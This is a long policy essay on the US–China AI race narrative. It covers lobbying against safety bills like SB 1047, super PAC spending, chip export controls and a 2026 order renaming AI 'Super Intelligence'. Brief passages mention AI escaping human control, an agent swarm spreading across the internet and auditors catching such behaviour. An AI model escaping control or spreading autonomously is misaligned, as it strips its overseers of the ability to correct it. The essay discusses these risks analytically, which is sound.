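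Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that two hostile governments would trust. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND wants the United States to start building technology now to verify possible agreements, as part of a strategy to keep its options open. The United States could do so without deciding whether to sign an agreement. If it waits until both governments want a deal, it may have no way to verify one.

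## Lobbying that treats all AI as one race

Before governments can pass rules like these, they have to overcome the companies that oppose them, and in the United States the opponents often bring up China. Their argument usually has three steps:

1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. This rule would slow AI down.
3. Therefore this rule would help China win.

The argument is persuasive because both premises can be true, but "AI" often means something different in each. The best evidence for the first premise comes from applications such as targeting software and factory agents, whereas many of the disputed rules cover only the most advanced general-purpose models. Suppose a state requires every company that spends more than $100 million on training a model to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The rule might delay the next chatbot, but it wouldn't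 delay the software that keeps a drone on its target when the radio link fails, because that software costs far less to train. The conclusion follows only if the drone software also depends on the delayed model.

Lobbyists can repair the argument by adding that useful applications depend on the newest general models. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude shows that this is sometimes true. But they then have to say how large the effect is, since a two-week delay matters little to a country with a six-month lead. They could also use "AI" to mean superintelligence in both premises. The first premise then needs its own defence, because a country that wins a race to superintelligence may lose control of what it has built.

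Some lobbyists do use "AI" to mean a single technology throughout their argument. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A strict rule on facial recognition probably would slow its development in the US, but senators still had to decide whether a lead in it was worth the loss of privacy.

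Much of the evidence on this lobbying comes from *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two colleagues. The paper traces how companies have used the race narrative to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. This narrative claims that the US and China are in a single AI race which one of them will win. Hashim edits Transformer, which published an article drawing on the paper and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that seem to have shaped American chip policy, and it has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses these ties, which matter because Anthropic is a party to several of the disputes below.

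*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes an earlier paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "Almost entirely" may go too far, since Chinese governments have funded some AGI research and the head of Alibaba openly wants superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related point that is harder to dispute, which is that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. A rule that applied to all of them would not make any one of them fall behind the rest.

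The five cases below differ in what the lobbyists wanted and in how well the argument supports it.

| Who and when | What they asked for | What it covered | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | Billions in government funding for OpenAI | AGI research | Only if China had an AGI project, which nobody has shown |
| Opponents of SB 1047, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Not for most applications, partly for open models |
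| US-China commission, November 2024 | A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Systems better than people at every task | No, because it lacks evidence and ignores loss of control |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright, relief from state laws | Almost all AI | Well for adoption, poorly for copyright |
| American Edge Project and Leading the Future, 2025–26 | One light national rulebook | State laws on many kinds of AI | Depends on the state law |

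### Two calls for an AGI project

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman wanted money for AGI on the grounds that China was building AGI, so he did not switch between meanings of AI here. But he lacked evidence. That July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the plan set targets for a large AI industry and did not describe a crash programme. The city of Beijing and the science ministry did not back an institute for general AI until 2020. Altman may have believed a rumour, and the account relies on people's memories of private meetings. But intelligence officials were unusually well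 placed to check the claim, and at least one did not believe it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its annual report, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the second part of that definition, they were asking Congress to race for superintelligence.

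Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report has almost 800 pages but offers no evidence for this claim, and it mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation. It does show that China wants an AI industry strong enough to survive American restrictions. The commissioners therefore treated a rival's industrial policy as a race to build a machine better than any human, and they offered no plan for controlling such a machine.

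Comparing AGI to the Manhattan Project also assumes that the country that builds it will control it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because physicists feared a German one. They overestimated the German programme, but the bomb stayed under American control and Washington still gained from having it. A country that raced for superintelligence because of a similar mistake might gain nothing. American politicians also overestimated a rival in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans had dozens.

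### California's SB 1047

The meaning of "AI" shifted most clearly in the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, write a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Probably no model on the market had reached that size. Training AlphaFold 2 took at most about a ten-thousandth as many operations.

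Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that warned SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

The warning was wrong for most applications. A start-up that built crop-monitoring or target-recognition software would have had no duties under the bill. A company that built its product on someone else's large model would usually have had none either, although it might have had to wait longer for the model's next version.

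Opponents had a better argument about open models. Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download and alter, and no developer can control what strangers do with their copies. If the law made publishing too risky, American start-ups might build on Chinese models instead. This worry looks more serious now that Chinese models are so popular with software developers, though SB 1047 did not cause that, because it never became law. The argument was more a reason to change how the bill treated open models than to reject safety tests. The bill's author narrowed the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled.

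Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes. The objection is a real problem for any rule based on training compute, but it has little to do with China. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that also applies to the largest developers.

### OpenAI's advice on the AI Action Plan

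In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper about the use of national security arguments against AI regulation, quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google similarly wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and Anthropic pointed to China's work on powerful AI with both civilian and military uses.

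The argument supports some of OpenAI's requests better than others. OpenAI wanted government agencies to adopt AI faster. Adoption is about applications, so the meaning of "AI" doesn't change during the argument, and an agency that uses AI well does become more capable, even if OpenAI also gains a customer. OpenAI also wanted data centres built faster. These would help the United States both apply AI and train new models, so the argument holds, but anyone who accepts premise 2 has to count the help with training partly as a drawback.

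The argument is weaker on copyright. OpenAI wanted to keep training models on copyrighted works without asking permission. It has a fair point that Chinese developers may use the same works whatever American courts decide, and that American models could end up with worse data. But a rule that made OpenAI pay authors would not necessarily take the data away. A target recogniser also learns from drone footage, not novels. OpenAI can make copyright a matter of national security only by assuming that national power depends on having the best general-purpose models.

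OpenAI also wanted relief from state AI laws, many of which have even less to do with great-power competition. A ban on fake nude images, for example, would do little to slow the development of AI that an army or factory needs.

OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with authoritarian AI from China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds the same idea among witnesses and calls it AI nationalism. In this view, American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Anyone who accepts this will tend to see a restriction on OpenAI as a restriction on the United States, whatever kind of AI it covers.

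### Advertising and elections

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 that warned of an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has said that a rush into uncoordinated state laws would hold back American companies and give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". His claim is too broad to judge as true or false, because some state laws apply to hiring software and others to the largest models, and each would affect competition with China differently, if at all.

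Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

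The network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). One affiliate is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, which may explain much of the difference.

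Some of the ads did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the network's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on one for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The ad praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Voters could not have learned from it which rules the donors wanted to stop. Gober won the nomination.

In New York, the donors' Democratic arm spent $8.2 million, over a fifth of the network's total, to defeat Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on safety policies and dangerous-capability tests for the largest developers. The network therefore spent the most against a co-author of a law that regulates frontier models and would not burden factories or hospitals.

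A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million to support Bores, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit in February, KERA News (2026) reported. Anthropic has stipulated that its donations may not be used for elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained less than its victory suggests.

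CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates the network had backed in other primaries, though a super PAC can raise its success rate by choosing people who would win anyway. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive of those races for the AI industry was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in close races also lost. By the next morning, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine defeats in the 12 competitive races decided so far, although much of the money in its total came from the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future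 had just over $20 million left. In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The 2026 midterm results are poor evidence of what voters think about China. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped them. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills may still want the United States to beat China, and may have no view on testing large models.

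### What the lobbyists get right

Many people who use the race narrative believe it. Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in background conversations with reporters, and basically said nothing else mattered. They had no AI company to promote. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a clearer financial interest, since he runs a hedge fund of over $1.5 billion that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. But someone who sincerely expects AGI soon would make the same investments.

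A lobbyist with an obvious financial motive can also have a sound argument. The software companies Palantir and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrates new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively would win. He wanted money for military AI because it is useful in war, so his argument doesn't depend on changing the meaning of "AI".

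The best reply to the charge that lobbyists confuse two kinds of AI is that general-purpose models also have military value. The NSA, for example, used Mythos to find software flaws. If a rule had delayed Mythos by a year and a Chinese company had built an equivalent model in the meantime, the United States would have lost something important. That would not be true of every rule or every new model, so a lobbyist who makes this argument has to explain which capability the country would lose and for how long.

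Differing state laws also burden companies. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide may face different definitions, notices and audits in each state, with few lawyers to handle them. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that lawmakers should act urgently because people are adopting AI "quickly, at scale". One federal law would solve this problem whether its safety requirements were weak or strict. Anthropic said that the nonprofit it supported opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". The two networks therefore disagree more about what national rules should require than about whether to have them.

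### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety regulation, tried to quantify the second premise in late 2025. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examines SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties.

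Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively, and he allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that extra staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the next likely demands, including outside audits and chips that report their location.

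If training becomes 2% more expensive, a budget that bought 10 times as much training as China can afford now buys about 9.8 times as much (10 ÷ 1.02). If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years and progress is steady, the added expense shortens that lead by about 0.9% (log 1.02 ÷ log 10), or three to six days.

The estimate treats delay mainly as an expense, which is probably its weakest point. If regulators took a month to approve each new model, customers would get each American model a month later even if the tests cost nothing, and a month is a sixth of a six-month lead. Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that several burdens of that size together might tip a close race. His figures apply only to laws that require disclosure and tests, not to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop large training runs altogether.

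Some of the rules could even extend the American lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which makes it harder for Chinese spies to copy them. Chips that report their location would help officials catch smugglers.

Alexander is more worried about laws that regulate uses of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A developer that spends billions on a model can absorb the cost of safety tests, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI. Since China hopes to win on applications, Alexander thinks such laws could help it more than safety rules would. He gives little weight to how the law might help someone whom a faulty system wrongly rejects for a job. But if he is roughly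 right about the costs, competition with China is a better argument against rules on narrow AI than against rules on the most advanced models. Yet Leading the Future spent the most against someone who had written a rule on the most advanced models.

### The dispute over chips

People who fear AGI have also blurred the distinction between the two kinds of AI. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The stated goal was to avoid helping China modernise its armed forces, according to The Wire China's *The world's AI ambitions are currently tethered to the U.S.-built cloud*. Transformer describes a second motive, the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Fear of AGI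 gained influence among officials after ChatGPT came out that November.

The officials argued that China must not reach AGI first, and that the United States should therefore withhold the advanced chips that would help it do so. They used a fear about one kind of AI to justify restricting nearly every kind. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China generally. Chip controls can't single out AGI, so the argument isn't strictly a fallacy. But officials who gave only a military reason left out part of their case, which made it harder for others to judge whether the danger justified the harm to ordinary Chinese firms. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* says poorly communicated controls have also led other countries to push out American technology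 companies in favour of local ones.

AI companies disagree about chip export controls, and both sides appeal to the AI race. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls.

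Anthropic and Nvidia have different ideas of what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory, for which a state should guard its best technology, from economic victory, which it likens to "racing to secure oil". To win economically, a state should sell its technology widely. Each company also prefers the definition that suits its business. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese developers, who become weaker rivals when they can't get enough chips.

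Chip export policy affects the American lead far more than the safety laws do. Alexander cites projections by the think tank IFP of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about 2. By comparison, the effect of the safety laws, a drop from 10 to 9.8, is tiny. Alexander therefore finds it inconsistent that David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, opposed safety regulation and also tried to loosen chip controls.

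Sacks answered that China would depend more on the United States if its AI ran on American chips, and would have less reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) likewise suggests that the export controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Alexander replies that China will develop its own chips regardless of what it can buy, and that its models are no more efficient than American ones. Even if Sacks is right about chips, it is inconsistent to treat a small loss of computing power from a safety law as a disaster while accepting a much larger loss when Nvidia profits from it.

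Anthropic warns that AI may escape human control but also wants the United States to stay ahead. The Internet Governance Project (2026) finds it odd that many of the big players want to believe both, because fear of AI is a reason to slow down and fear of China is a reason to speed up. Amodei tries to reconcile the two by proposing that democracies use their lead to gain time for safety, but this depends on the other side not speeding up in response.

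*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race narrative may push China to speed up. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

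## When official language calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

The race argument is most persuasive when listeners overlook the difference between a drone's software and a machine smarter than any person. The US executive branch has used one name for both since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that AI researchers were already using the term for something else.

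### The order and its reasons

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's wish to rename AI to July 2025, when he complained at the launch of the AI Action Plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that all American documents would say "Super Intelligence" and that he hoped the world's would too. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

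Trump's stated reason is that "artificial intelligence," a term the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a summer research workshop, undersells the technology. He argues in the order that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they help people achieve what was previously impossible.

That is a fair description of a model like Mythos, but the new name applies to far more than frontier systems. Trump took its definition from an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information, automatically turns it into a model and uses the model to work out options.

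An email spam filter does all of this. It reads each message, compares it with patterns learned from mail that people marked as junk, and decides which folder to put it in. The order's definition of Super Intelligence therefore covers the filter. It would also cover a superhuman mind, at least while that mind worked towards goals that people gave it. A mind that escaped control and pursued its own goals would fit the definition less well, though a lawyer could argue that the system only has to be *able* to pursue human goals.

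The order binds only the executive branch, as far as the law permits, and covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Agencies have no deadline for adopting the new terms, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order. Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies.

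The State Department has extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles but exempted legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, however, applied the new term to the past by referring to the previous administration's "SI policies". Someone reading that phrase in ten years might conclude that President Biden had a policy on superintelligence.

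### The missing definition

Most lawyers who have commented see little immediate legal effect. In *AI by any other name?*, Jennifer Dickey, a privacy and AI lawyer, calls the change linguistic rather than a rewrite of American AI law. The law firm Wiley agrees in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal law covers the same technologies until Congress changes it.

Trump may ask Congress to do so. The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI, including possible changes to the definition of AI. No draft had been reported by 6 December, but one may exist, since Kratsios only had to send it to the president.

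The simplest draft would keep the old definition and change only the name. Congress would have to replace the term in many laws, but the laws would apply to the same systems as before. Another draft could reserve SI for systems that outperform people. This would give the government a legal term for something close to superintelligence, but most of what agencies now call SI would no longer qualify.

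A narrow definition could also disrupt other laws. Wiley expects the changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and several agencies' legal authority for AI research. If Congress replaced "AI" with a narrowly defined "SI" throughout these laws, a programme funding crop-forecasting software might lose its legal basis. The drafters would probably have to keep the old term for ordinary systems, which would defeat much of the purpose of the order.

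On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that SI offered great opportunities for growth and science, and that governments should not create new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Wiley thinks these points will probably shape Kratsios's proposal. If they do, he is more likely to propose a broad definition for promoting the technology than a narrow one that could support a ban.

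### The accord with AI companies

Technology executives signed an accord at the White House on the day of the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the accord and the order were separate documents, though some coverage conflated them. *Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’ in New Executive Order* (Williams, 2026) reported that the companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether models operate as intended, and to set up controls that stop AI from hacking other systems. Trump posted a page of signatures online, including those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

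These promises address a real danger. An outside auditor might spot behaviour like that of the OpenAI swarm before a model reached customers. Amodei had called for outside evaluators only weeks earlier. According to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as proof that working with companies is better than regulating them.

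However, the accord is only "morally binding", so it carries no penalty for companies that break it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies that deceive the public, and a broken promise sometimes counts as deception, but the FTC would need a precise promise to enforce. Inside the Suits had found no text of the accord on the White House website by 5 October.

Trump calls the document the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but none of its reported terms limits how capable a model may become. A foreign diplomat who saw only the title could reasonably think the leading American companies had accepted rules on building superintelligence, when they had agreed to audits and controls on hacking.

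The same problem affects the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump also gave leading roles to the chairman of the FTC and the head of the government's personnel office, which suggests that the force's job is much wider than the defense against superhuman machines that its name implies.

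### Who has adopted the name

The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, so they may report to the state about "AI" and receive federal guidance about "SI".

Dickey considers this the main practical difficulty, because the two terms may refer to the same systems in some documents but not in others. For example, a federal contractor might ask its suppliers whether their products use SI. A supplier whose payroll software has a simple fraud detector should answer yes if the contractor is using the term in the federal sense, which covers all AI, and no if it means superintelligence. If the supplier guesses wrong, it could lose the contract.

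Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected on 1 December. He guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless referring to a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super ...". Lieu cannot commit his colleagues to this, but his party will control Congress from January, so Kratsios's definition may find few supporters there. Lieu's definition keeps the distinction between ordinary and superhuman AI but would exclude superhuman systems that are not language models.

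Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have mostly complied but often use both names on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to protect the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance SI for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their titles. The government's main website on the subject, AI.gov, changed more thoroughly. On 2 October it used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By the end of the month it was called SI.gov and did not use "AI" at all.

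Officials also have a political reason to comply, since Trump has called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" the enemy. On 13 November a telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States, and a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, and added that he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin was almost joking, but anyone who heard only the answer could have thought a superhuman machine might have grounded the flights.

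Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the name more aspirational than accurate. Technology executives have been more welcoming. Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with investors. But Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, recently used "superintelligence" in its older sense when he warned that people might not be able to control it.

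The government's term, "Super Intelligence", differs from the older term, "superintelligence", only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same in speech. Even specialists mix up the spellings. The summary above Dickey's article says that agencies must use "superintelligence", and Giella writes it as one word when describing the order, although she later explains the difference.

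### Talks between the United States and China

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The two governments' published accounts matched closely on both points. The accounts had differed much more that May, after talks on AI in Geneva. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials stressed their objections to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

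The nuclear promise rules out handing the launch decision to any machine, whether a simple automatic system or a superintelligence, so renaming AI cannot change its meaning. But the promise covers only who makes the decision. A president could order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, and this would not break the promise because a person would still have made the decision.

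The American and Chinese governments' channel for AI incidents dates from September 2026. Amodei was still writing about steps towards a hotline in November, so the channel may not be fully working yet. A channel like this needs precise language. An American officer who reported an "SI incident" could mean that a drone had hit the wrong ship or that a swarm of agents was spreading across the internet. The Chinese officer would need to know immediately which it was, because the first calls for restraint at sea and the second for disconnecting computers.

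In Shenzhen in November 2026, the two sides reached a further understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with the use of nuclear weapons. It may also require less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who launches 500 drones and lets them choose their own targets is involved, as is one who must approve every target. The two governments would have to specify which level of involvement they require before either could accuse the other of breaking its word.

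Bessent used the term SI to describe the Shenzhen understanding, following the president's order, which classes a targeting system as SI. But the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and leaves both countries free to build a superintelligence. Bessent had ruled out an American pause two months earlier. Someone who knew only the older meaning of the term could conclude from his description that Washington and Beijing had agreed to keep superintelligence under human control, which would be a much greater achievement.

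Translation makes this worse because Chinese has different terms for AI (*rengong zhineng*) and superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*, literally "super intelligence"). A word-for-word translation of Bessent's term would mean superintelligence, while a translation of what he meant would have to use the ordinary Chinese term for AI, whose English equivalent Trump ordered American officials to avoid. A Chinese account of the talks that refers to AI and an American one that refers to SI can therefore appear to describe different promises when they describe the same one.

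### Bans, treaties and public opinion

Several of Trump's recent remarks have two readings. Hendrix quotes the first in the table below, and Inside the Suits records the other two.

| Trump's words | If SI means all AI | If SI means superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" | The country with the best AI tools and industry gains most | The first country to build a superhuman system dominates the rest, provided it keeps control |
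| Xi is "all in to SI, as I call it" | China is putting AI into its factories and phones | China is racing to build a machine smarter than any person |
| "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" | He supports the AI industry | He wants what the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit |

Trump probably meant the first reading in at least the last two cases. In the second case, that reading also fits the evidence on China much better. An American who understood the remark in the other sense would have a mistaken reason to support a race to superintelligence. Trump's meaning may also change from one remark to another. On 4 December he said that SI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which makes little sense if SI includes ordinary tools such as spam filters.

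A ban is fairly safe from this confusion if it defines its terms, because courts apply a law's definition even when it differs from ordinary usage. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar define superintelligence in their bill, so Trump's order would not extend their ban to spam filters. Dickey and Wiley are right that the label changes little about what such a ban covers. The label is more likely to affect whether the bill passes. An opponent can now tell voters that Sanders wants to outlaw what the government calls SI, which includes the software that reads their chest scans. The sponsors would have to explain the difference between the two meanings before they could defend the bill.

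Treaties carry a greater risk, because states often leave a disputed term undefined to reach agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones but could not agree on what "heavy" meant. American negotiators announced their own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced, and many Americans considered this a violation. The next treaty, in 1979, defined a heavy missile by its weight and the weight it could carry.

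An agreement on "Super Intelligence" could fail in the same way. Lawyers normally read a treaty's words in their ordinary sense, unless the parties clearly intended a special one. China could argue that superintelligence ordinarily means AI that surpasses people, while the United States pointed to its own broad definition, or the two could swap positions if that suited them. Negotiators can avoid the problem by leaving the name out and describing what they want to restrict, such as training runs above a certain size. Biden and Xi did this in their 2024 nuclear statement, which is partly why it worked well.

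The name probably matters most in public debate, which has no definitions section. In an experiment published in 2011, the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked Americans whether "global warming" or "climate change" was real. About 60% of Republicans accepted climate change but only 44% accepted global warming, while the wording made almost no difference to Democrats. Those two names refer to roughly the same thing, whereas "SI" covers very different things, so people may answer a question about one of them while thinking of another.

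The effect of this language on public opinion is hard to predict. The White House has launched a Super Intelligence competition for children, and people who encounter the term there may find it harder to see why anyone would want to prohibit superintelligence. But "super" could also make ordinary software sound dangerous and turn people against useful tools in hospitals and factories. Either mistake would hurt the case for separating the two kinds of AI, because the public would need to accept narrow AI while rejecting superintelligence.

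The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support one of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, but that support is hard to measure when official language calls all AI "Super Intelligence." If a pollster asked Americans today whether they supported developing super intelligence, someone who likes using a chatbot might say yes. To learn whether the condition had been met, the pollster would have to ask whether people wanted a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything.
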